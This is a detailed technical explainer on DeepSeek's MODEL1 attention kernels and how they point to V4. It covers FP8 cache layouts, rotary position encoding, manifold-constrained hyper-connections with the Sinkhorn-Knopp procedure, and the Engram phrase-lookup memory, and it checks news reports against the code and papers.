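Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, reported 28 mentions of MODEL1 "across 114 files". Since 28 mentions can appear in at most 28 files, 114 is presumably the number of files in the library or the update. The find was interesting because MODEL1 had its own code, which TechNode reported differed from V3.2 in KV cache layout, sparse attention handling and number format.

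In a copy of the library on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, the file *flash-mla/csrc/params.h* lists only two model types, V32 and MODEL1. The V32 label covers V3, V3.1 and V3.2 because all three use keys of the same length. DeepSeek needed another label only for a model whose attention had a different shape.

### Why attention code reveals a model's dimensions

A kernel is a piece of code that runs on a graphics chip. An attention kernel reads many keys and values for every token the model writes, so small inefficiencies add up. Programmers make the kernel faster by fixing the key length and cache entry size in the code instead of letting them vary. The compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, can then plan exactly what goes into the chip's small, fast working memory.

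FlashMLA's decoding code, which runs each time a model generates a token, accepts only keys of 576 or 512 numbers and only 64 or 128 attention heads, according to the copy on Hugging Face. It identifies the model by the length of its keys, treating 576 as V32 and 512 as MODEL1. DeepSeek therefore had to disclose these dimensions to publish working code, even if a neutral label could hide the new model's name.

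DeepSeek probably published the code early so that other developers could prepare for the model's release. Several open-source programs for running language models rely on FlashMLA, and they cannot support a new model on release day without kernels that fit it.

The new key length also suggested a new base model. Each layer produces its keys with trained matrices, and shortening the keys from 576 numbers to 512 changes the shape of those matrices. DeepSeek had made V3.1 and V3.2 by training V3 further, but this change would have required retraining the attention in every layer. Still, the code alone could not rule out that MODEL1 was an experiment DeepSeek never meant to release.

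### How the two models store a token

Each entry in V3.2's KV cache has 576 numbers, which would take 1,152 bytes at two bytes each. FlashMLA stores most of them in one byte each, so an entry takes only 656 bytes. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, described this format in September, when V3.2-Exp came out, so developers could compare MODEL1 with it.

The one-byte format is FP8, short for 8-bit floating point. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with one part for the rough size of a number and another for its digits. In the variant DeepSeek uses here, one bit gives the sign, four give the size and three give the digits. The largest number it can represent is 448, and the values it can represent between 4 and 8 are 0.5 apart. In BF16, the usual two-byte format, values in that range are 1/32 apart.

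To make good use of so few values, the code rescales the numbers in groups. It divides the largest number in each group by 448 and rounds the result up to a power of two, which becomes the group's scale factor. It then divides every number in the group by this factor and stores the results in FP8, along with the factor. Multiplying the stored numbers by the factor approximately recovers the originals.

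Suppose the largest number in a group is 5. The code divides 5 by 448, which gives about 0.011, and rounds that up to the next power of two, 1/64. It then divides each number in the group by 1/64. The 5 becomes 320, which FP8 can represent exactly. A 0.1 becomes 6.4, which is rounded to 6.5 and later read back as about 0.102.

One very large number can make the other numbers in its group less accurate. If the largest number in the group were 500, the scale factor would be 2, and a value of 0.01 would come back as about 0.012, an error of 17%, compared with about 2% for the factor of 1/64. Smaller groups limit this loss of accuracy, and MODEL1 uses groups of 64 numbers, while V3.2 uses groups of 128.

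MODEL1 also stores the scale factors more efficiently. A power of two is fully described by its exponent, which fits in one byte, but V3.2's format uses four bytes for each factor. The conversion code on Hugging Face gives both layouts in full:

| Part of a cache entry | V3.2 | MODEL1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-byte numbers | 512 (512 bytes) | 448 (448 bytes) |
| Two-byte numbers | 64 (128 bytes) | 64 (128 bytes) |
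| Scale factors | 4 (16 bytes) | 7 (7 bytes) |
| Padding | none | 1 byte |
| Total | 656 bytes | 584 bytes |

PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update* compared 576 bytes for MODEL1 with 656 for V3.2. The MODEL1 figure leaves out the scale factors and the V3.2 figure includes them, so the real saving is 72 bytes, not 80.

MODEL1's code does use 576 bytes for each token, though. It stores tokens in blocks, with all the scale factors together at the end. V3.2 already used this layout for the small separate cache that helps it select tokens. This layout probably makes memory reads more efficient, because Nvidia chips fetch memory in pieces of 32 bytes, and 576 is a multiple of 32 while 656 is not.

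V4 uses the same format. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each key has 512 numbers, with the 64 that encode position stored in BF16 and the rest in FP8, which takes nearly half the storage off a key kept entirely in BF16. This fits the code, where a key takes 584 bytes, compared with 1,024 for 512 two-byte numbers.

However, the new format makes each cache entry only 11% smaller than in V3.2. V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens is about a tenth the size of V3.2's, mainly because V4 compresses several tokens into one entry and so stores far fewer entries.

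### Position in the keys and values

The 64 two-byte numbers encode a token's position in the text. Without them, attention would compare a query with each key in the same way regardless of the key's position, and would have trouble distinguishing "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

DeepSeek's models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which treats the 64 numbers as 32 pairs, and each pair as a point on a plane. RoPE rotates each point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair.

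Take a pair that turns by one degree per token. For a query at position 510 and a key at position 500, the rotations are 510 and 500 degrees, and the match between them depends only on the difference of 10 degrees. It would be the same at positions 1,510 and 1,500. With *R* for the rotation that belongs to a position, a query *q* at position *m* and a key *k* at position *n* give:

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q\cdot R_{n-m}k$$

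Rounding errors in these numbers would make the positions less precise. They are kept in two bytes each for accuracy, according to a comment in the interface code on Hugging Face.

V3.2 adds the 64 position numbers to 512 others, for a total of 576, while MODEL1 has 512 in total, including the 64. Data Party THU's *What DeepSeek's Secret "Model1" Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM* called this a return to 512 dimensions, although V3, V3.1 and V3.2 all used 576. The article also split V3.2's numbers into 448 and 128, but the code has 512 and 64. Its writer used Google's Gemini to analyse the code.

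The same article and Gülen reported that MODEL1 had "Value Vector Position Awareness". The name, which sounds like a new component, fits a change visible in the dimensions. FlashMLA takes a token's key and value from the same cache entry. In V3.2, the key is the whole entry of 576 numbers, and the value is only the 512 without position encoding. In MODEL1, the key and the value both have 512 numbers, so the value has to include the 64 that are rotated to encode position.

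V4's values do carry position in this way, and this creates a problem. Attention adds up the values of earlier tokens, each rotated by its own position in the text. The same passage would therefore produce a different result at the start of a document than at the end. DeepSeek fixes this by rotating the result backwards by the position of the current token. If *a* is the attention weight of an earlier token and *v* its value before rotation, then:

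$$R_{-m}\sum_n a_n R_n v_n = \sum_n a_n R_{n-m}v_n$$

After this step, only the distance between the tokens matters, as with the keys. vLLM's explanation of V4 includes this derivation.

The guess about the values was right, but Data Party THU's explanation for it was probably wrong. The article suggested that DeepSeek wanted to stop information about position from fading in long texts. According to DeepSeek, the position encoding gets into the values because V4 uses one vector as both key and value, and the backward rotation is a "countermeasure" to this.

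### The second cache

MODEL1's attention could also read from two caches. The decoding function took the usual KV cache as "k_cache" and, optionally, a second cache as "extra_k_cache", with its own list of entries to read. In the code's comments, DeepSeek explained only that the model would use these extra tokens in addition to those in the first cache. PaperAgent compared two versions of the code and found that DeepSeek had removed a remark describing this feature as specific to MODEL1. The connection was still easy to find, because the test code on Hugging Face uses the second cache only with keys of 512 numbers.

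PaperAgent called this a "two-stage cache" but did not explain its purpose. The V4 report explains that V4 compresses earlier text, and that a token can use a compressed entry only if the entry covers text before it. The most recent tokens are usually the most relevant, but they may not be in any such entry yet. With compressed entries alone, a token near the start of a text would have no entry to use in the layers that compress 128 tokens into one.

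V4 therefore also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed. It attends to them and the compressed entries in a single operation, so the term "two-stage" is a little misleading.

Some of the numbers in the test code match V4 even more closely. A copy that was online by March, about a month before V4's release, measures the speed of MODEL1's attention with these settings:

| | Smaller setting | V4-Flash | Larger setting | V4-Pro |
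|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Entries from the first cache | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Entries from the second cache | 512 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

For V4, the first cache holds the recent tokens, and the last row gives the number of compressed entries that its sparse attention selects. Another test file on Hugging Face, for prompt processing, pairs 64 heads with 512 entries and 128 heads with 1,024.

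The tests also divide the first cache into blocks of 256 entries and the second into blocks of 64 or 2. V4 compresses text by a factor of 4 in some layers and 128 in others, and dividing 256 by these factors gives 64 and 2. vLLM uses the same block sizes for the compressed entries when it runs V4.

From these settings, a careful reader in March could have worked out that DeepSeek was preparing two models, one with twice as many attention heads as the other. It is unclear whether the January update already included the settings. Gülen, TechNode, PaperAgent and Data Party THU mention none of these numbers.

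The attention sink is another match between MODEL1 and V4. Normal attention weights add up to one, so a head has to draw on earlier tokens even when none is relevant. V4 adds a learned term, the sink, to the sum used to normalize the weights, so they can add up to less than one. If the tokens contribute 3 to that sum and the sink contributes 1, the weights add up to 0.75.

The interface code in Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a copy that was online by February, has an option that does the same calculation. This is weaker evidence than the second cache because the code also accepts the option for V3.2.

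### Support for Nvidia's Blackwell chips

DeepSeek wrote the MODEL1 code for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800, and for their successor, Blackwell. Blackwell was already in use, reportedly even at DeepSeek, when Gülen called it "forthcoming".

FlashMLA's code for MODEL1 was better adapted to Blackwell than its code for V3.2. For a model with 128 heads, the V3.2 code runs a 64-head kernel twice, once for each half of the heads, while the MODEL1 code has a kernel that handles all 128 together. DeepSeek had evidently put some work into making the new model fast on Blackwell. Blackwell support alone was not a sign of a new model, since FlashMLA could run V3.2 on the chip too.

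Data Party THU suggested that DeepSeek might have chosen 512 dimensions to suit these chips. That is possible, but the code doesn't show why DeepSeek chose that number, and MODEL1 also had a Hopper version.

V4 runs on both chip generations in vLLM. The MODEL1 kernels are for running a finished model, so this support isn't evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. DeepSeek publishes its models, and companies outside China can freely buy Blackwell chips to run them, so it had a reason to support Blackwell even if it owned none.

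### Whether MODEL1 was V4

vLLM's code for V4 settles the question. To write a token with V4 on Nvidia chips, vLLM can call FlashMLA's decoding function. It passes the recent uncompressed tokens as "k_cache" and the compressed entries as "extra_k_cache". V4's keys have 512 numbers, and FlashMLA treats every model with keys of that length as MODEL1. When vLLM runs V4 through this function, it is therefore running the MODEL1 code.

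MODEL1 was probably V4. DeepSeek could have written this code for a different model, but that model would have needed the same dimensions, mixed number format, two head counts and numbers of selected entries as V4, as well as a second cache.

Code from the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads is also consistent with MODEL1 being V4. Its *Source code for mate.flashmla* has a "model1" function that takes a compression ratio as an input. V4's attention needs this ratio because it compresses tokens together, which V3.2 does not do.

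FlashMLA treats both V4 models as MODEL1 because their keys are the same length, even though V4-Flash has 64 heads and V4-Pro has 128. Developers correctly inferred that MODEL1 was V4 in January, three months before the release.

Gülen and Data Party THU were wrong about Engram, a module that looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens, which is not among the architectural changes that DeepSeek lists for V4. Gülen mentioned "potential implementations" of it in MODEL1 and expected V4 to include it. Data Party THU listed it among MODEL1's new mechanisms, but cited only "community discussions" and guessed that it was a way to store or compress the KV cache. Engram is separate from attention, so a library of attention kernels was unlikely to contain it.

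### What the code could not show

The MODEL1 code did not indicate V4's size. A model calls the same attention kernel once in every layer, so the kernel's code does not depend on the number of layers, which is 43 in V4-Flash and 61 in V4-Pro. The kernel also does not handle the experts, which hold most of the parameters. The number of attention heads suggests at most that one model is larger than the other. V3.2 has 128 heads, like V4-Pro, but less than half as many parameters.

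Developers also could not calculate how much memory a long text would need. They knew the size of one cache entry, but not how many layers would store entries or how many tokens each entry would cover.

The code contained no release date. Gülen linked MODEL1 to a mid-February launch, but that date came from the January report. Programmers can write and test a kernel with random numbers as soon as they know a model's dimensions, long before the model has finished training. Working code in January was therefore consistent with a release in February or April, or with no release.

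The MODEL1 code was not evidence of coding ability either, because a model's skill depends mostly on its size, data and training. V4-Flash-0731, for example, runs on the same attention code as the April version but did much better on independent tests.

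## Hyper-connections: a paper whose method V4 uses

On 31 December 2025, nine days before the January report, DeepSeek posted a research paper about the path that carries information from one layer of a model to the next. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to widen this path without making training unstable. V4 uses their method with the same settings.

### Residual connections

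A layer of a language model doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it to that vector, and the sum goes on to the next layer. This shortcut around the layer's own computation is the residual connection, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015 with an image-recognition network called ResNet. If *x* is the vector and *F* is the layer's computation, then:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

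Each layer of V3 takes two such steps, one for attention and one for the feed-forward part. With 61 layers, that makes 122 steps.

The final vector is the original input plus all the corrections, so the input gets through unchanged. This matters most in training, when the software calculates how a change in the last layer's output would affect the loss, then passes this information, the gradient, back through the earlier layers. If every step multiplied the gradient by 0.9, only 0.2% of it would be left after 60 steps, and the first layers would hardly learn. The residual connection gives the gradient a route on which nothing multiplies it.

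Developers have barely changed this part of the model in a decade. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, found DeepSeek's change refreshing because most developers modify attention, normalisation or the experts instead.

Most language models use a form of residual connection in which the vectors entering successive deep layers become very similar, so the later layers contribute little. An older form avoids this, but its gradients tend to vanish. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two problems to the ends of a seesaw.

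### Several copies of the signal

Zhu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, proposed replacing the single path with several. The model makes *n* identical copies of a token's vector at the start, and the copies then drift apart as they pass through the layers. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4*, each step is:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

- *X* is a matrix with one row for each copy.
- *A* is a list of *n* weights that combine the copies into one vector, which the layer takes as its input.
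- *F* is the attention or feed-forward computation, as before.
- *C* is a list of *n* weights that determine how much of the layer's output goes to each copy.
- *B* is an *n* by *n* matrix that mixes the copies with each other. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the share of old copy *j* that goes into new copy *i*.

Suppose there are two copies, and each is a single number instead of a vector: 10 and 2. If both weights in *A* are 0.5, the layer receives 6. Say it computes a correction of 1, and *C* sends all of the correction to the first copy and half to the second. *B* keeps 0.7 of each copy and adds 0.3 of the other, which gives 7.6 and 4.4. Adding the corrections gives new copies of 8.6 and 4.9.

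The layer still receives one vector of the usual size, so four copies do not quadruple the compute for attention or the experts. The copies also do not enlarge the KV cache, because the model computes keys and values from the layer's single input.

The weights can change from token to token. At each step, the model computes them from the current copies and adds a fixed part that it learned in training.

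Zhu and colleagues tested this on models with a billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The ordinary model averaged 62.5% on their benchmarks. The average was 62.3% with one copy, 63.8% with four, and 62.8% with eight, although the loss with eight was about as low as with four. A mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters converged 1.8 times as fast with four copies.

### Why free mixing fails

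Nothing in the original method limits the numbers in *B*. Suppose *B* keeps 0.8 of each copy and adds 0.3 of the other. If both copies are 10, both become 11, a gain of 1.1. That looks harmless, but the next step multiplies the result again:

$$1.1^{60} \approx 304$$

A gain of 0.9 would instead shrink the signal to less than 0.2% of its original size. The gradient passes back through the same matrices, so it grows or shrinks in a similar way.

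The largest model that Xie and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters and 30 layers, which make 60 steps. They trained it with unconstrained hyper-connections, multiplied the *B* matrices of successive steps together, and took the largest row sum of the product, ignoring minus signs, as the gain. The gain peaked at about 3,000, which is growth of only about 14% per step if spread evenly over the 60 steps. The loss jumped after about 12,000 of the 50,000 training updates, and the gradients became unstable.

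Zhu and colleagues had seen no loss spikes with hyper-connections in their billion-parameter models. They also started training with every *B* set to the identity matrix, which leaves each copy unchanged, so the gain began at 1 and could move away from it only during training. The problem may well appear only in larger models.

Keeping *B* at the identity would prevent the problem, but then the copies could not exchange information directly. Xie and colleagues wanted to keep that exchange. In a preliminary test, a learned *B* alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding a learned *A* and *C* brought the total reduction to only 0.027.

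### Mixing without amplification

The paper's solution, mHC, requires *B* to be doubly stochastic, which means it has no negative numbers and every row and column sums to 1. The matrix with 0.7 and 0.3 meets this requirement, but the one with 0.8 and 0.3 does not.

Each row sums to 1, so each new copy is a weighted average of the old ones and cannot be larger than the largest of them. Each column also sums to 1, so mixing divides each old copy among the new ones without changing the total. In the example, the copies add up to 12 both before mixing (10 and 2) and after it (7.6 and 4.4). The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold however many layers the model has.

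The layers can still make the signal grow by adding their outputs, as they can in any residual network. To see what the constraint does, take the average of all the copies, written with a bar:

$$\bar{x}_{l+1} = \bar{x}_l + \bar{c}_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

*B* has dropped out because mixing changes only the differences between copies, not their average. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that, on this average, mHC is exactly a residual network.

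Mixing can also reduce the differences between copies. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a gap of 8 between two copies shrinks to 3.2 after one mixing and 1.28 after two. If every step mixed this strongly, the copies would soon be nearly identical, apart from the new differences that *C* introduces. To keep information in separate copies over many layers, a model has to learn matrices close to the identity.

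DeepSeek also limits the other weights, keeping those in *A* between 0 and 1 and those in *C* between 0 and 2. With negative weights, the copies could cancel each other out.

### The Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure by hand

The numbers that the model first computes for *B* can be positive or negative and can have any sum. To turn them into a doubly stochastic matrix, DeepSeek uses a procedure that Sinkhorn and Knopp published in 1967. It replaces each number with its exponential, which is always positive. It then divides every column by its sum, divides every row by its sum, and repeats the two divisions.

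Take a 2 by 2 matrix with 1.1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. The exponentials are about 3, 1, 1 and 1. In the first round, the columns sum to 4 and 2, and after dividing by these, the rows sum to 1.25 and 0.75:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\text{columns}}\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.5\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\text{rows}}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.333&0.667\end{pmatrix}$$

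The rows now sum to 1, but dividing them has upset the columns, which sum to 0.933 and 1.067. The second round brings them much closer:

$$\xrightarrow{\text{columns}}\begin{pmatrix}0.643&0.375\\0.357&0.625\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\text{rows}}\begin{pmatrix}0.632&0.368\\0.364&0.636\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns now sum to 0.995 and 1.005. After the third round, they are within 0.0004 of 1:

$$\xrightarrow{\text{columns}}\begin{pmatrix}0.635&0.367\\0.365&0.633\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\text{rows}}\begin{pmatrix}0.634&0.366\\0.366&0.634\end{pmatrix}$$

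DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds to save time. Matrices with very uneven numbers need more rounds than this one, so some small errors remain. They are all in the columns, because each round ends with the rows. The column sums determine the gain of the gradient, which Xie and colleagues found to deviate slightly from 1.

### DeepSeek's experiments

Xie and colleagues trained models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all smaller variants of V3. They made three versions of the largest: one with ordinary residual connections, one with unconstrained hyper-connections and one with mHC. Both kinds of hyper-connection used four copies. Each version had 4.1 billion active parameters and trained on 262 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of V4-Pro's 33 trillion.

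With mHC, the gain over many layers peaked at about 1.6 instead of 3,000. The loss did not jump, and the gradients were about as steady as with ordinary residual connections. The final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, so the mHC model gave the correct next token about 2% more probability in relative terms.

The benchmark scores of the three versions, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Subject | Ordinary | Unconstrained | mHC |
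|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
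| Average | | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

The mHC model beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 4.5 points. Unconstrained hyper-connections had already gained 3.6 of those points, despite unstable training. The constraint added the other 0.9 on average, but lowered the MATH score by 0.4. The paper gives only one score per model on each benchmark and no margin of error, so differences this small could be chance. The constraint's main benefit is probably that it lets a company use hyper-connections in a very large training run without much risk of failure.

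None of the eight benchmarks tests coding, which was the main subject of the January report.

The advantage over ordinary connections declined only slightly as the models grew from 3 to 27 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues say that larger training runs inside DeepSeek confirmed this, but they give no results from those runs.

With four copies, mHC made training take 6.7% longer. The extra arithmetic is tiny, but the chip has to move much more data. For each token, an ordinary residual step reads two vectors from memory and writes one. A simple implementation of hyper-connections with four copies reads about 21 and writes about 13.

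DeepSeek reduced this by merging operations that use the same data into single kernels. In the kernel that updates the copies, this cut the vectors read from 13 to 5 and the vectors written from 12 to 4. It also saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, and rearranged the training schedule so that chips could exchange the larger signals during other computations.

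### Who read the paper as a preview

At first, most people who saw the paper as a preview connected it with R2, the expected successor to R1. Business Insider's *China's DeepSeek kicked off 2026 with a new AI training method* (2026) named R2 as DeepSeek's next flagship and quoted analysts calling the method a "striking breakthrough". Gülen's *DeepSeek introduces Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for R2* (6 January 2026) made the connection in its headline, but the article only suggested that models like R2 could benefit.

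After the January report, attention moved to V4. On 15 January, *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026), a South China Morning Post article in The Star, discussed the paper alongside speculation about V4 and R2. The developer post Software Engineering 3.0 Era's *Will Programmers Have a Rough New Year?* stated before the release that V4 was built on mHC.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research* gave two reasons for expecting the method in a future model: DeepSeek's papers had often described techniques that later appeared in its models, and Liang had uploaded this paper himself, as he had with research behind V3 and R1. Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency* (2026), a Bloomberg report, noted that Liang's name came last among the 19 authors.

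These grounds were reasonable but not strong, because Liang was also an author of the January paper on Engram, which V4 does not use. The mHC paper contained better evidence. It twice mentioned large training runs inside the company, and it described adapting mHC to the scheduling system that DeepSeek used to train V3, which would have been a lot of engineering for a 27-billion-parameter experiment.

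Software Engineering 3.0 Era correctly reported that V4 would use mHC, but wrongly claimed that a residual path four times as wide would let the model handle very long code. The wider path carries information about one token from layer to layer, while attention draws on earlier tokens. Xie and colleagues trained their models on sequences of only 4,096 tokens, so their experiments don't show how mHC affects long contexts.

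### mHC in V4

V4-Pro and V4-Flash both use four copies and 20 rounds of the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure. The formulas in *DeepSeek-V4* are also the same as in the paper.

Each step needs 24 weights: four for *A*, four for *C* and 16 for *B*. In V4-Pro, the four copies have 28,672 numbers in total, so computing the 24 weights from them takes about 688,000 parameters. Over 122 steps this comes to around 84 million parameters, a negligible part of the model's 1.6 trillion. The extra time is more noticeable. *DeepSeek-V4* repeats the figure of 6.7%, which would add about 11 days to a 160-day training run.

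It is unclear how much mHC improved V4, because *DeepSeek-V4* compares the base models of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, but not a version of V4 with ordinary residual connections. V4 also has a new attention mechanism, a new training algorithm and more than twice as much training data as V3. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's good results against the much larger V3.2 to improvements in architecture, data and training together. The best evidence for mHC's effect is therefore still the experiment on a 27-billion-parameter model, about a sixtieth the size of V4-Pro.

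mHC did not prevent V4's loss spikes, which DeepSeek traced to the experts and the router. That isn't a failure of the method, whose purpose is to make hyper-connections about as stable as ordinary residual connections.

Later work raises doubts about whether V4 needs the full method. In September, the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reported in *DeepSeek mHC多流残差坍塌失效了？* (2026) that the model mostly reads from and writes to about two of the four copies. In layers 22 to 42, *B* is close to the identity matrix. These layer numbers fit V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, if the count starts at zero. Removing the least-used path lowered the average score on six tasks by at most 0.38 points. This suggests that the finished model doesn't need all four copies, though the extra ones may have helped during training.

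Tencent has already simplified the method in its Hy4 preview, a 770-billion-parameter model from August that fixes *B* at the identity and drops the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure, according to 虎嗅网's *腾讯混元发布Hy4 preview* (2026). This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's preliminary test, where *B* produced most of the improvement. But that test added *B* first and never tried a learned *A* and *C* without it, so *A* and *C* alone might have achieved much of the improvement.

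DeepSeek acknowledged in April that V4's architecture was "relatively complex" and said it would try to reduce future models to the essential parts. DeepSeek has kept a form of mHC so far. The technical report for a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a version called "Single-Pass mHC".

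## Engram and the other January papers

Engram is a module that lets a language model look up stored information about short phrases instead of working it out each time. Researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced it on 12 January 2026, three days after the January report, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They call the approach conditional memory. Several commentators expected V4 to include Engram. DeepSeek left it out, but used it in V4.1-Flash, released in September.

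### Why a model would look up phrases

An ordinary language model has no table of phrases, so it has to build up the meaning of "Princess of Wales" from separate tokens. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that traced this process in "Diana, Princess of Wales" by translating a model's internal state at the token "Wales" into words. In the first two layers, the words described a country in the United Kingdom. In layer 4 they described a title held by queens, and they did not describe Diana herself until layer 6.

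So the model used six layers to compute something that is the same every time. A table could supply it early on and leave more layers for harder work.

### How a lookup works

Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", and each word is one token. The numbers below are from the paper's main test model, which has 27 billion parameters.

Engram first normalises the tokens. Models give "Wales", "wales" and "Wales" with a space in front different token numbers so that they can reproduce text exactly. Engram treats all three as the same token. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23%, from about 129,000 tokens to 99,000.

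Engram then takes the last two tokens, "of wales", and the last three, "princess of wales". A table with a row for every possible sequence of three tokens would need nearly a million billion rows. Engram instead uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence into an address in a much smaller table. It multiplies the token numbers by constants and combines the results with XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The remainder when the combined number is divided by the table's size can serve as the address.

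For example, suppose "princess", "of" and "wales" are numbered 5, 2 and 9, the constants are 3, 7 and 11, and the table has 31 rows. Multiplying each word's number by its constant gives 15, 14 and 99. XOR combines these into 98, and dividing 98 by 31 leaves a remainder of 5, so the phrase belongs to row 5. The same words in reverse order would give row 3.

Many phrases share each row. To tell them apart, Engram uses eight tables for each phrase length, each with its own hash function. Two phrases may share a row in one table, but almost never in all eight. Each table has about 2.3 million rows of 80 numbers. For "Princess of Wales", Engram fetches 16 rows, eight for the last two tokens and eight for the last three, and joins them into one vector of 1,280 numbers.

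This vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, but it may not always be useful. The words "of Wales" could be about a royal title or a coastline, and the rows also contain traces of other phrases. Engram therefore has a gate that determines how much of the vector to use. It computes a key *k* and a value *v* from the vector, and compares the key with *h*, the model's current state at that token:

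$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h)\cdot\operatorname{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *norm* rescales a vector to a standard size, *d* is the number of entries in the vector, and σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. Engram multiplies the value by this number, mixes in results from a few earlier positions, and adds the result to the model's state. Attention has already added information from the rest of the text to *h*, so the gate can open in an article about the royal family and stay nearly shut in one about the coast.

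The test model uses mHC with four copies of the signal. The copies share the tables, but each has its own gate.

Cheng and colleagues found high gate values at the ends of fixed expressions in both English and Chinese, including "Princess of Wales", "Alexander the Great", "By the way" and the Chinese term for the Four Great Inventions. This suggests the gate works as intended, but they showed only the gates that best matched such patterns and noted that some of the others had no clear meaning.

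Training fills the tables, which then stay fixed like the model's other parameters. Nothing from a user's prompt goes into them.

### Why the tables can sit in ordinary memory

The router chooses experts based on the model's current state, so the server can't identify which ones a token needs until the token reaches their layer. The server therefore usually keeps all the experts in the graphics chips' own fast, expensive memory.

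Engram's addresses depend only on the tokens, so as soon as the server has the latest token, it can calculate every address and start fetching the rows from its ordinary memory while the graphics chip computes the first layer. It needs to fetch only 1,280 numbers, or about 2.5 KB at two bytes each, however large the tables are.

The first Engram module is in layer 2 because in layer 1 the chip would have to wait for the rows, and the gate would have no context because no attention would have taken place yet. In tests with a single module in a smaller model, layer 2 gave the lowest loss, and the loss rose as the module moved deeper.

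To measure the slowdown, Cheng and colleagues added an Engram table of 100 billion parameters to two dense models and kept the whole table in ordinary memory. Even at one byte per parameter, the table would not have fitted into the 80 GB of memory on the H800 chip they used. The model with four billion parameters slowed by 1.9%, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and the one with eight billion slowed by 2.8%.

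These results are encouraging, especially since the server fetched every row from ordinary memory, while in practice it could keep the most common phrases on the chip. But the test used small dense models and texts of at most 1,024 tokens. The researchers also deliberately excluded the movement of data between chips, which a large mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips requires.

*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, a March 2026 paper by other researchers, proposes keeping Engram's tables in memory that several servers share.

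### Dividing parameters between experts and memory

Engram's parameters take little compute to use, but a model with a fixed total needs fewer experts to make room for them. Cheng and colleagues tested this trade-off in models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. Each model used about a tenth of its parameters for any one token, and they varied how much of the rest went to Engram.

The loss fell and then rose as Engram's share of the unused parameters grew. In the larger model, it was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with about a fifth of those parameters in Engram. At both model sizes, the best share was between 20% and 25%, and even a share of 60% did about as well as no Engram at all.

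Without Engram, the model has to work out common phrases by computation, but too much Engram leaves too few experts for context-dependent work, which a fixed table can't do.

An improvement of 0.014 is small, a relative increase of about 1.4% in the probability of the correct next token. The best share may also differ in a model like V4-Pro, which has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, compared with about 10 times for the models in these tests.

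### The comparison of 27-billion-parameter models

For the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. They then trained a second model on the same data in the same order, but reduced the routed experts per layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram. Both models had the same total size and used 3.8 billion parameters per token. A third model had the same experts as the second but a larger Engram, which brought its total to 39.5 billion parameters.

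| Benchmark | Subject | No Engram, 27B | Engram, 27B | Engram, 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| CCPM | Classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| MBPP | Coding | 46.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
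| PopQA | Facts about people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
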